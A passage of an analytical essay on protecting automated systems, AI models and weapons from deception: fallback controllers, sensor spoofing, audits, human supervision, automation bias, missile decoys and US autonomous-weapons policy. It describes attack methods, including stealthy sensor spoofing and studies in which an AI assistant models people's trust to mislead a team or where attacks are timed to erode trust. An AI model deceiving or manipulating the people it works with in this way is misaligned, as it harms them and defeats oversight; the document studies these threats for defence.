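Designers can limit the harm a system does when its complex part fails, even if nobody can prove that this part will resist deception. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor hands control to a much simpler controller whenever the machine is about to leave the region from which the simple controller can keep it safe. The simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify both it and the monitor. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used the older control rules of the 747.

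Suppose a delivery drone with a top speed of 20 metres a second must never cross a certain line, and the simple controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from top speed takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres. If the monitor checks the drone's position ten times a second, the drone can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must take over when the drone is 52 metres from the line. The drone then does not cross the line whatever the complex controller does, even if a printed patch has fooled its vision model.

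The calculation assumes that the monitor has the drone's correct position. If that position comes from GPS, an opponent with a transmitter can make the drone appear to be 300 metres from the line when it is about to cross. The monitor needs a source of information that an attack on the complex controller does not also corrupt. It also needs protection from subversion, which a kernel like seL4 can provide by isolating the two controllers' software from each other.

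An opponent may trigger a system's fallback on purpose, just as an attacker can lock someone out of an account by repeatedly entering the wrong password. For example, hovering in place is a poor fallback for an aircraft over an enemy position, even though it is safe over a field.

### Sensors that check one another

Independent sensors can provide the information a monitor needs, although adding more sensors is not always enough. If two sensors disagree, the system can detect that something is wrong but not which sensor is right. With three, it can take a majority vote, but if two are GPS receivers, a single transmitter can send false signals to both and control the result.

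Pajic's *Securing Autonomy for Contested World* presents a way to defend drones against loud sound, which at the right pitch can disrupt the tiny motion sensors that keep them level. The defence detects sensor readings that conflict with a model of the drone's physics, then switches to a controller that relies on GPS, a compass and the speed of the rotors. The drone brakes, recovers a near-hover and flies on, less smoothly than before, until the attack ends. In a test with half-second bursts of interference every two seconds, the drone repeatedly detected the attack and recovered.

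A physics model will not expose an attacker who controls all of the relevant sensors. Pajic's results show when such an attack can succeed without detection. They apply to machines that are stable with their controllers working but would drift further and further off course without them. A simple example shows how. Let x be the machine's distance from its intended path and u the controller's correction, and suppose that from one step to the next

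x(next) = 1.1x + u

so that, without corrections, any error grows by 10% a step. The attacker reports a false distance, y = x − s, and lets the gap s grow by 10% a step as well. Then

y(next) = 1.1x + u − 1.1s = 1.1y + u

which is exactly how an honest reading would behave. The controller keeps y near zero while the machine itself moves away. If s starts at one centimetre, it reaches about 1.2 metres after 50 steps and 138 metres after 100.

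Pajic uses a number, ε, to measure how well such an attack hides. The definition implies that, for any detector, the chance of an alarm during an attack exceeds the chance of a false alarm by no more than ε. If ε is 0.05, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate will catch the attack at most 6% of the time. Under the conditions of Pajic's theorem, an attacker can make ε as small as they like and still push the machine any distance.

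Occasional readings that an attacker cannot forge can expose an attack early. Suppose the machine receives such a position reading every 20 steps, accurate to half a metre. In the example, the gap is about 45 centimetres at step 40, which is too small to detect, but 3 metres at step 60, so the check at step 60 exposes the attack long before the gap reaches 138 metres. Pajic shows a similar idea for a line of vehicles driving close together, where data integrity is guaranteed only some of the time.

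The uncompromised sensor also has to measure the quantity that the attacker is falsifying. Many self-driving cars combine a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly. Pajic and colleagues therefore planted false laser returns directly behind a real car, along the camera's line of sight. The camera image was consistent with a car in that direction, and the false returns put it at the wrong distance. The attack worked in simulation against Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and a few corrupted frames were enough to produce dangerous predictions.

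### Checking what a machine does

A machine's behaviour can provide evidence when its sensor reports are doubtful. Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, simulated a fleet of driverless taxis in San Francisco using real demand records. A central server sends each passenger a taxi based on the taxis' reported positions. A compromised taxi falsely reports that it is at the passenger's location, is assigned the job and never turns up. One such taxi was enough to destabilise a fleet whose 35 uncompromised taxis could otherwise meet demand, and unmet requests kept accumulating.

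Francos and colleagues gave the server two kinds of evidence about each taxi. The first is the quality and consistency of its signals, which indicate whether its reported position is likely to be genuine. The researchers calibrated this measure on real recordings of GPS spoofing. The second is its record of pickups, expired requests and reassigned jobs, which shows whether it does the work. The server quickly detected large lies about position. When attackers kept their false positions close to their true ones, the signals looked more normal, but the server still detected them, more slowly, from the missing pickups. Using both kinds of evidence led to the lowest costs and left the fewest compromised taxis in service, with few honest ones removed by mistake.

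The compromised taxis in this attack never collect anyone. A more patient attacker could have them collect some passengers to keep a decent record, but would then do less damage. Judging machines by results therefore limits the harm an attacker can do while keeping a decent record, at least where the results arrive soon and each failure is small. Passengers whose requests expired before the server identified the compromised taxis still missed their rides.

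The method also assumes that each taxi has one permanent identity. Without that, an attacker could invent a new taxi each time the server removed one, or invent dozens at once. Someone has to secure the identities by other means, such as cryptographic keys in the vehicles.

### Limits on area, time and authority

Some limits bound the harm without any need to detect an attack. Recall the program that approves expense claims. If it can pay at most $200 per claim and ten claims per employee per month, a dishonest employee can take at most $2,000 a month from it, however cleverly they word the claims. In general, the most an opponent can gain is

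largest allowed action × actions per day × days until somebody checks

None of these numbers depends on how well the program recognises fraud, so an owner who cannot improve the program can still reduce the product, for instance by reviewing payments every week instead of every month.

The same reasoning lies behind trading halts in markets, restrictions on where and for how long a weapon may operate, and narrow permissions for language-model agents. In each case, something outside the limited system has to enforce the limit. A spending cap enforced by the bank holds even if an opponent completely controls the program that approves the claims, whereas a cap written into that program's instructions can fail if the program is deceived. Limits on area and time also need trustworthy measurements. Many machines get both their position and the time from GPS, so a counterfeit signal could defeat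 both limits at once.

Tight limits also add work when no one is attacking. With a $200 cap, a person must approve every $300 hotel bill. Whether the limit is worth the extra work depends on the threat model and on how many bills exceed the cap.

### Checking an election without trusting the machines

It is possible to check the outcome of an election even if someone has subverted every voting machine. Ronald Rivest and John Wack introduced the concept of software independence in 2006. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election result. A scanner that counts paper ballots can meet this definition because people can still count the ballots by hand, but a machine that stores votes only in its memory does not.

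Counting every ballot by hand is expensive, and a sample is usually enough. A risk-limiting audit, a method that the statistician Philip Stark introduced, has a fixed maximum chance of confirming a wrong result. Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob by 60% to 40% in an election with a million ballots, and officials set the risk limit at 5%. One version works like this:

1. Start with a score of 1.
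2. Draw a ballot at random and read it by eye. Multiply the score by 1.2 if the vote is for Alice (0.6 divided by 0.5) and by 0.8 if it is for Bob (0.4 divided by 0.5).
3. Confirm the result when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%. If the score stays low, count all the ballots by hand.

If the first 150 ballots contain 90 votes for Alice and 60 for Bob, the score is 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or about 20.5, and the audit can stop.

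To see why the risk is at most 5%, suppose that Alice did not really win. Then at least half of the ballots are for Bob, so each draw multiplies the score by at most 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1 on average. The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair or losing bets and never borrows. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The proof does not depend on how the voting machines behave, and they could all be running an opponent's software.

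The number of ballots the audit must check depends far more on the margin than on the number of voters. If Alice's reported share were 51%, the audit would need about 15,000 ballots on average. For a very close race, officials might as well count them all.

This procedure still requires trust, but in things that ordinary people can watch. Officials must guard the ballots between the vote and the audit, and their choice of which ballots to draw must be unpredictable. The ballots must also record what the voters wanted. If a machine prints the ballot and the voter does not read it, an attacker can make the same change to both the paper and the electronic record, and the audit will confirm the wrong winner.

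Few other systems can use this arrangement. Voters create or check the independent record themselves when they vote, but no one makes a separate record of what a drone's camera should have recognised. Elections also leave weeks to correct a mistake before the winner takes office, whereas a missile strike cannot wait for an audit and a network defence program would be useless if it took a week to block an intruder.

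When an answer is much easier to check than to produce, people can rely on it without trusting the system that produced it. For example, anyone can check a program's factorization of a large number by multiplying the factors together. Proofs can be checked in a similar way. Sun and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof, to check the theorems behind dual smoothing, so readers can accept the theorems without trusting whoever wrote them.

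An audit based on random sampling measures averages, so it protects against an opponent only when they need to change the average. It works for elections because an opponent has to change many votes to change the winner. To turn a real 50–50 tie among a million voters into a reported 60–40 win, they must falsify 100,000 votes, and a random sample will almost certainly reveal fraud on that scale. But a sample of 150 expense claims out of a million would almost certainly miss a single false one.

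## Does a human supervisor make up for a system that can be deceived?

An audit checks a sample of decisions after they have taken effect. A supervisor can check each one beforehand, which might catch the single false expense claim that a sample would miss.

### The case for a human check

In an article for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks recommends keeping humans "in (or on) the loop" of military AI, where they either approve each action or watch and step in when needed. He argues that people are typically unaffected by the altered images and signs that fool a machine, so a person working with the machine can notice its mistake and correct it. For example, an altered picture of a turtle that a classifier labels as a rifle still looks like a turtle to a person, and a driver still stops at a stop sign with tape on it.

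The supervisor does not have to be better than the machine at its job, as long as the two fail on different inputs. Suppose an attack fools the machine with probability m, and the supervisor then fails to catch the error with probability h. The attack succeeds with probability

m × h

If m is 90% and h is 1%, fewer than one attack in a hundred succeeds. Few of the technical defences described so far come close to that.

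The attack on KataGo supports this argument. An amateur who watched the board and could overrule one move might well have saved games that the superhuman program lost, because people could see that the ring of stones was in danger.

However, h is the supervisor's miss rate when the machine has been fooled, in circumstances the opponent helped to choose. It may be much higher than that of a rested person looking carefully at a picture of a turtle.

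### Do people see through adversarial images?

Psychologists disagree about how differently people and machines see adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people can often tell how a machine will misread one. Dujmović and colleagues (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and depended on which images and answers the experimenters offered. It fell almost to chance when they controlled for such factors. This dispute matters little for supervision, because a person who can guess that a machine will call a daisy a jaguar can still recognize that the image shows a daisy.

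Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) pose a bigger challenge to Danks in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two versions of the same picture and let them look for as long as they liked. In a typical trial, the researchers had altered one version so that neural networks would rate it as more like a cat, and asked which version looked more like a cat. The alterations were small, between 2 and 16 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants chose the version that the networks rated higher about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

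People are therefore susceptible too, but the effect is small, and neither answer in these trials was really wrong. Veerabadran and colleagues say that under ordinary conditions the main content of an image dominates people's judgement. A person would still recognise Danks's turtle as a turtle. The effect could matter more for images that are already ambiguous, such as a blurred vehicle in drone footage, and these are the cases a machine is most likely to refer to a person.

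### How people respond to wrong advice

Supervisors usually see the machine's answer as well as the evidence, and the answer can change how they judge the evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. It can make people act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission).

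*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. The participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct.

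Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This chance peaked at 25% and fell to 16% for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn explain this pattern by arguing that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

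These figures measure reliance rather than error, since some of the changes were to correct answers. Participants were also poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without time pressure, where guessing would average 2.5. People who can barely do a task themselves have little basis for rejecting advice about it, so they are unlikely to notice when an opponent has fooled the machine.

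Future army officers were misled less often than civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They analysed only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. The advice was wrong in only about half of all trials in these rounds. In those trials, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

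The cadets had studied AI and military decision-making, but they were also better than the civilians at recognising aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52%. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores. The study cannot show that training caused it, partly because the civilians had taken the test three years earlier.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates people's distrust of AI because, judging by the number of trials, the count appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had no reason to change it.

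The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone "extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration, which it is in ordinary conditions. But when an opponent deceives a well-tested system, its test record stays the same, so the cadets would still be more likely to follow its advice.

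### Operators under cyberattack

The wrong advice in those surveys came from a random draw, not an enemy. *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019; a different Horowitz) studied people whose machine was under attack. In a simulation, 32 US Air Force officers operated an unmanned ground vehicle through eight missions, helped by Sentinel, an automated aid that was supposed to warn them of cyberattacks.

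When Sentinel raised a false alarm, 95.3% of the officers' responses were highly desirable. They could check the vehicle, find nothing wrong and carry on. When Sentinel missed an attack, the officers still became more suspicious and looked for more information, but they took longer to respond and their responses varied widely. The researchers classed 17.2% as less desirable and another 21.9% as overreliance on the system.

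The officers often noticed an attack that the detector had missed, which supports Danks. But h was still far above 1%, even though the officers were taking part in an experiment about cyberattacks and had only a few missions to watch. The percentages are also rough, because there were only 32 officers.

Officers who were more suspicious made worse decisions and took longer to make them. This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the poor performance, because a confusing attack could cause both the suspicion and the poor performance. The dissertation behind the study, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, treats the idea that someone means harm as a critical part of suspicion. Gay and colleagues note that military training normally teaches operators to trust their systems, so operators get little practice at this kind of thinking.

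Operators may also fail to notice when a system becomes less reliable. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues gave 22 drone operators in a US Army simulator a target-detection aid that was either 90% or 70% accurate. They expected trust in the aid to differ clearly between the two groups but found no reliable difference, though the sample was too small to rule one out. If the result holds, an opponent could triple an aid's error rate, from 10% to 30%, without much change in how far operators trust it.

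There is little evidence from more realistic conditions. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few US military research programmes on AI or autonomy focused directly on trust between people and machines. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent army programme that surveyed and recorded 114 soldiers during events that included mock battles and live fire with armed robots. The team was still analysing its data and reported no results on whether soldiers notice when an enemy deceives a robot.

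### Why a good record can make supervision worse

A supervisor who has seen a system work well for a long time may be worse at catching an attack. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People using an aid that sometimes fails have a reason to keep checking it and get practice at doing so.

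Checking takes effort, and most checks of a reliable system find nothing. Suppose each check takes a minute and a missed attack would waste a week of work, or 2,400 minutes. Checking is then worth the time only if the chance of an attack on each decision is above 1 in 2,400. A supervisor who has seen 10,000 good decisions in a row could reasonably conclude that the chance is lower and stop checking, and a patient opponent can wait until then to attack.

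Supervisors also have less time for each decision as machines take on more of the work. A person who must approve 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift without breaks has about 14 seconds for each. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US military's Maven Smart System let 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. That is a large gain in normal performance, but if the workload is the same, each person has about a hundredth as much time per target to notice that something is wrong.

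The most serious problem is that the supervisor may receive the same false data as the machine. If an operator had followed the White Sands drone only through its reported GPS position, h would have been close to 100%, however alert the operator was.

Danks accepts this limit. Intelligence and surveillance systems collect far more data than people can look at, so AI has to filter it first. Some sensors now do part of the filtering themselves and may not keep the original image, which leaves a person nothing to check. Even if the image is kept, there may be no time to look at it. Danks's extreme example is a decision about nuclear weapons, which a human would make using a picture of the world that AI helped to create. An opponent could fool the human just by corrupting that picture.

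### Attacks on trust itself

An opponent can also try to change how much the supervisor trusts the machine, for example by making the supervisor trust it too much. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), researchers attached persuasive explanations to wrong answers from an AI and showed them to more than 200 people. Most participants based their decisions on the explanations, and their trust in the AI did not fall substantially. Designers often add explanations so that people can catch a system's mistakes, but this works only if an opponent cannot write the explanations.

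A hostile assistant can also learn when people are most likely to believe it. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions as a team. The people did not know that the assistant was working against them. It modelled how their trust changed over time and used this to steer the team towards bad decisions. *Learning to Lie* reports that the assistant harmed the team with each of the two trust models tested, one based on earlier theories of trust and one learned from data.

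An adversary can also take the opposite approach and make people distrust a system that works. Joel Thompson's 2021 thesis, *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*, treats an enemy's trust in its own AI as a military target. Thompson, then a captain in the US Marine Corps, argues that users who lose trust will either stop using the AI or check it so closely that they lose its advantage in speed. The thesis is theoretical and includes no experiment.

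A few attacks could do a lot of damage by making the operator stop trusting the AI. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and its operator, working alone, is right 80% of the time. An opponent causes ten obvious mistakes, and the operator switches the AI off for the next 1,000 decisions. The operator then makes about 200 errors, where the AI would have made 50. The ten attacks have caused 150 extra errors without the opponent interfering with any of those 1,000 decisions.

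Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, tested which attacks most reduce people's reliance on an AI. They asked 225 people to identify birds in photographs with the help of an AI that was 96% accurate when not under attack. In the first 16 tasks, the researchers altered five of the photographs to make the AI misidentify the bird. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for others chose birds that most people find easy to identify, so that the AI's mistakes would be obvious. The last ten tasks were of medium difficulty, and the AI got all of them right.

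People who had seen the AI fail on easy birds agreed with it significantly less often in those last ten tasks than people who had seen it fail on random ones. The effect was small, explaining about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. The size of the AI's errors made no clear difference. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Every participant saw some attacks, so the experiment cannot show how much reliance fell compared with no attack.

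Lu and colleagues then designed a program that estimates a person's current trust from their behaviour and decides whether the benefit of the next attack outweighs its downsides, including the risk of exposure. On several datasets of human behaviour, the program got better results for the attacker than fixed schedules or simple rules did.

These results complicate the case for a human check. An error that people can easily see is easy to correct, but it also damages trust the most. *Position* (2025), a paper on the human side of adversarial attacks, similarly argues that a visible attack makes the system seem unreliable and leads people to disengage from its later help. The turtle labelled as a rifle might therefore be an effective attack even if every supervisor spots the error, if they then ignore the system when it reports a real rifle.

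Distrust can also spread from one machine to others. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports a simulation in which 161 students supervised four drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or hostile. For some of the students, one drone was right only 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Students who did not know the drones' accuracy trusted all four about equally. Those who knew it, and learned after each answer whether they had been right, gave the less accurate drone a lower trust rating, but this did little to improve their decisions. The simulation did not include an enemy, but the result suggests that corrupting one drone could reduce the use of a whole fleet.

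### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor first needs information that the opponent has not corrupted. For example, someone watching a drone's position on a map can compare it with the landmarks in the drone's camera view, which a false GPS signal does not change. This works only if the camera feed is genuine and the supervisor knows the area or has a good map. Having a second person watch the same screen helps much less than having a separate source of information.

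They also need enough time to use that information. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reduced people's overreliance on an AI assistant by adding forced pauses, timed according to how much the person trusted it. The participants were laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses, and nobody was attacking the assistant. A one-minute pause does little harm when someone is reviewing an expense claim, but a missile defence crew may not have that long.

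A supervisor who notices an attack can help only if they have the authority to act on it. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case even an unbiased officer will act on its errors. Horowitz and Kahn say that a practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to the fatal Patriot missile accidents of 2003. An organisation can also weaken a supervisor's authority less formally, for example by asking for a written explanation when they overrule the machine but not when they approve its decision.

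Practice against deception may be the easiest of these to provide. If real attacks come once a year, staging one a week gives each supervisor about 50 times as much experience with them. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) proposes mixing such tests into normal work. Its system plants objects for robots to find and gives human analysts images whose correct labels are already known. Team members who fail too often are trusted less and are repaired, retrained or replaced. In computer simulations, far more missions succeeded under attack with this system, but no real people took part.

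Staged attacks also let an employer measure h. By the rule of three, a supervisor who catches all of 60 staged attacks probably misses no more than about 5% of attacks like them. The tests have to be unannounced, resemble what an opponent would do, and vary, because supervisors can learn to recognise a fixed set just as a classifier can. The employer should also count how often supervisors wrongly overrule a sound system, since a supervisor who rejects everything would catch every attack.

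If a supervisor lacks independent information, or the time or authority to act on it, the owner should assume that h is 100% when estimating the risk of an attack. Protection then has to come from the machine's own resistance and from limits on the harm it can do.

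## How far can automated weapons be trusted against an enemy?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The crews supervising the batteries had the authority to hold fire, but nearly everything they knew about the approaching aircraft came from the Patriot system, and they had very little time to look for other information.

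### The Patriot shootdowns

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky. Its software classifies each one, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radar transmitters). Depending on the mode, the software either recommends a launch or carries it out unless someone intervenes.

On 23 March 2003, a battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, and the battery's crew shot it down. The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. The software's criteria for such missiles were broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's crew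 were also still waiting for communications equipment that would have given them a better picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot software misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the battery shot it down. Between these two incidents, a US F-16 pilot was warned that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, and the pilot fired at the source. It was another Patriot battery, and nobody was hurt.

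In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against Iraqi missiles but found that its largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, not the war it was in. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If every sortie had passed a battery and the software had mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been about friendly aircraft. The board also noted that the radio identification system had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and nobody had fixed it.

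All of this resulted from ordinary faults and broad rules, in conditions that the designers had not expected. Iraq did not imitate a missile or corrupt the software.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That was sensible with many friendly aircraft in the sky, but the designers had automated Patriot because a heavy missile attack leaves people too little time to respond. An army that no longer trusts the automatic mode enough to use it loses some of its protection against the kind of attack it bought the system to stop. An enemy who could provoke one such accident might therefore gain more from the restrictions that followed than from the loss of the aircraft.

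### Decoys in space

An enemy is likely to use decoys to deceive a missile defence. The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is meant to stop a small number of long-range missiles, such as North Korea's. Its interceptors collide with warheads in space, during the middle part of the warheads' flight.

The system has to pick out the warhead from everything else the missile releases, which engineers call discrimination. In space there is no air to slow a balloon more than a warhead, so the two follow the same path. An attacker can put the warhead inside a metal-coated balloon and release it among empty ones. Radar cannot penetrate the coating, and a small heater in each empty balloon can match the warmth of the one with the warhead. The atmosphere eventually strips the balloons away, but too late for an interceptor that works only in space.

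By 2017 the United States had 44 of these interceptors, and they had hit the target in a little over half of their tests since 1999. If each has a 55% chance of hitting the object it aims at, four independent shots at the same object would hit it about 96% of the time. But if a single missile releases nine decoys that the defence can't distinguish from the warhead, firing four interceptors at every object takes 40 of the 44. If the software instead identifies the wrong object as the warhead with high confidence, all four interceptors will be aimed at that object and the warhead will get through.

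Some early flight tests included balloon decoys, but these looked different from the warhead, and the engineers gave the interceptor information in advance about what to expect. In *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), Laura Grego, George Lewis and David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the tests were highly scripted and had not included the countermeasures a real enemy would be expected to use. The Pentagon's own test office was more favourable, and in its annual reports in the late 2010s it credited the system with a demonstrated ability to defend against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures". The two judgements are compatible, because a test with decoys that the defence can recognise resembles the fixed attack sets described earlier. Success in such a test is little evidence of how the system would perform against decoys designed to defeat it.

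*Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society study by a panel of physicists and engineers, examined attacks by ten or fewer fairly unsophisticated missiles. The panel concluded that few of the main difficulties had been solved, and that many would probably remain for at least the 15 years the study covered.

A defender can avoid decoys by destroying a missile before it releases them, while its engines are still burning. This is part of the plan for Golden Dome, the larger shield that President Trump ordered in 2025. The panel estimated that countering a rapid salvo of ten solid-fuelled missiles this way would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in July 2025 that he believed every element of the physics was proven, and that the open questions were whether it could be done economically and at scale. His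 confidence in the physics is broadly consistent with the panel's estimate, which is largely about scale.

### How quickly a record expires in Ukraine

Missile defence engineers have to guess what an enemy's decoys will look like, but in Ukraine each army sees the other's countermeasures within weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian jamming units had adapted, the hit rate was 6%.

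A long record can hide such a collapse, so in this kind of war the date of a success rate matters as much as its size. Suppose an army fires 900 shells with a 70% hit rate and then another 100 with a 6% hit rate. Its overall hit rate is still about 64%, but the next shell probably has only about a 6% chance of hitting.

Defensive systems, including Patriot, have had the same trouble. A US inspector general's report on the second quarter of 2025 described how Ukraine struggled to use Patriot consistently against Russian ballistic missiles, which Russia had improved to change course in flight. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37% in August to 6% in September. Shortages of interceptors and changes in Russia's choice of targets may account for some of that fall. Still, Patriot's software predicts where a missile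 is going, and a late manoeuvre makes that prediction wrong.

Decoys also fool people and machines working together. In 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that wooden copies of Ukraine's HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russia later began sending cheap unarmed drones among its armed ones to make Ukraine waste interceptors on them.

Onboard autonomy is partly a response to jamming. A small attack drone normally needs a radio link to its pilot, and jammers often cut that link in the last few hundred metres. If software on the drone can lock on to the target and finish the flight, losing the link at that stage doesn't stop the attack. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate of such drones at about 70% to 80%, compared with 10% to 20% for manually piloted ones. The figures aren't from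 a controlled trial, but the gap is large enough that some gain would remain even if they were exaggerated a fair amount.

That gain is real resistance to jamming, but it may not protect against other attacks. The drone now depends on recognising what its camera sees, so smoke, camouflage and dummy vehicles become more useful against it. Both armies have also flown drones that trail a thin optical fibre instead of using radio, which defeats jamming without any autonomy but leaves a physical link that can break. Russia's Geran drones have similarly moved from navigating by satellite signals to navigating by stored pictures of the terrain. Each change made some of the other side's equipment and test results less useful.

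### What the US directive requires

The main US policy on such weapons accounts for an enemy who adapts. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests.

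These measures must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get an operator's input before continuing.

The directive defines failure just as broadly. It lists cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys alongside human error and coding mistakes. Subversion and deception therefore count as failures, as a broken part does, and a programme manager cannot excuse a bad result by saying the enemy caused it. The first version of the directive, from 2012, already reflected some of this view, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

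The 2012 version required tests and training to "ensure" that weapons worked against adaptive adversaries. The new wording, "sufficient confidence", is weaker but more realistic, since no test can ensure that. The directive never defines "sufficient". It reasonably ties the standard of testing to the consequences of an unintended attack or of interference by outsiders, but leaves officials to decide what that means for each weapon. In the section on testing, the stated purpose of the tests is still "to ensure" that systems work against adaptive adversaries.

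Applying the phrase "realistic and practicable" also requires judgement. Testing needs some limit, because no weapon could pass a test against every conceivable countermeasure. But what is practicable changes, as the spread of Russian spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad showed.

#### Who has to approve a weapon

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

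This is one of the directive's best ideas, but it applies only to modified weapons. If the enemy changes and the weapon does not, the text doesn't clearly require the three officials to review the weapon again. A separate rule partly covers that case by requiring the armed services to monitor whether changes in the weapon or its environment call for more testing. That monitoring would have mattered far more than the review for Excalibur, which fell from 70% to 6% in six weeks with no change to the shell.

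The directive also requires proof, before a weapon is fielded, that people can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Tests of weapons that use AI must confirm that their algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data. Ukraine's experience suggests that this is valuable, because a weapon that resists today's jamming but takes a year to update may soon be less useful than a less resistant one that can be updated in a week.

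Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One is an operator-supervised system that defends an occupied base against missiles or other equipment when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle. Patriot seems to fit this description. The exemption is understandable, since such defences are often old, familiar and urgently needed, but Patriot was responsible for the 2003 shootdowns. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements.

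The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate section on testing, so on a plain reading the tests still apply. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the fiscal 2026 defense act.

#### What falls outside it

The directive does not apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so a program that attacks an enemy's network on its own needs no approval under it. An official quoted by DefenseScoop (2023) believed that the 2012 version had also excluded these capabilities, and pointed to other policies on the subject.

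The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. This matters because an enemy can fool a weapon through the systems that supply its targets. Suppose an unarmed drone photographs a decoy, a program labels it a rocket launcher, and an officer approves a strike by a semi-autonomous missile. The directive covers the missile, which worked perfectly, but not the drone or the program, where the deception happened.

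Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. It said the directive revised the 2012 policy but did not radically change it.

### The order to rewrite it

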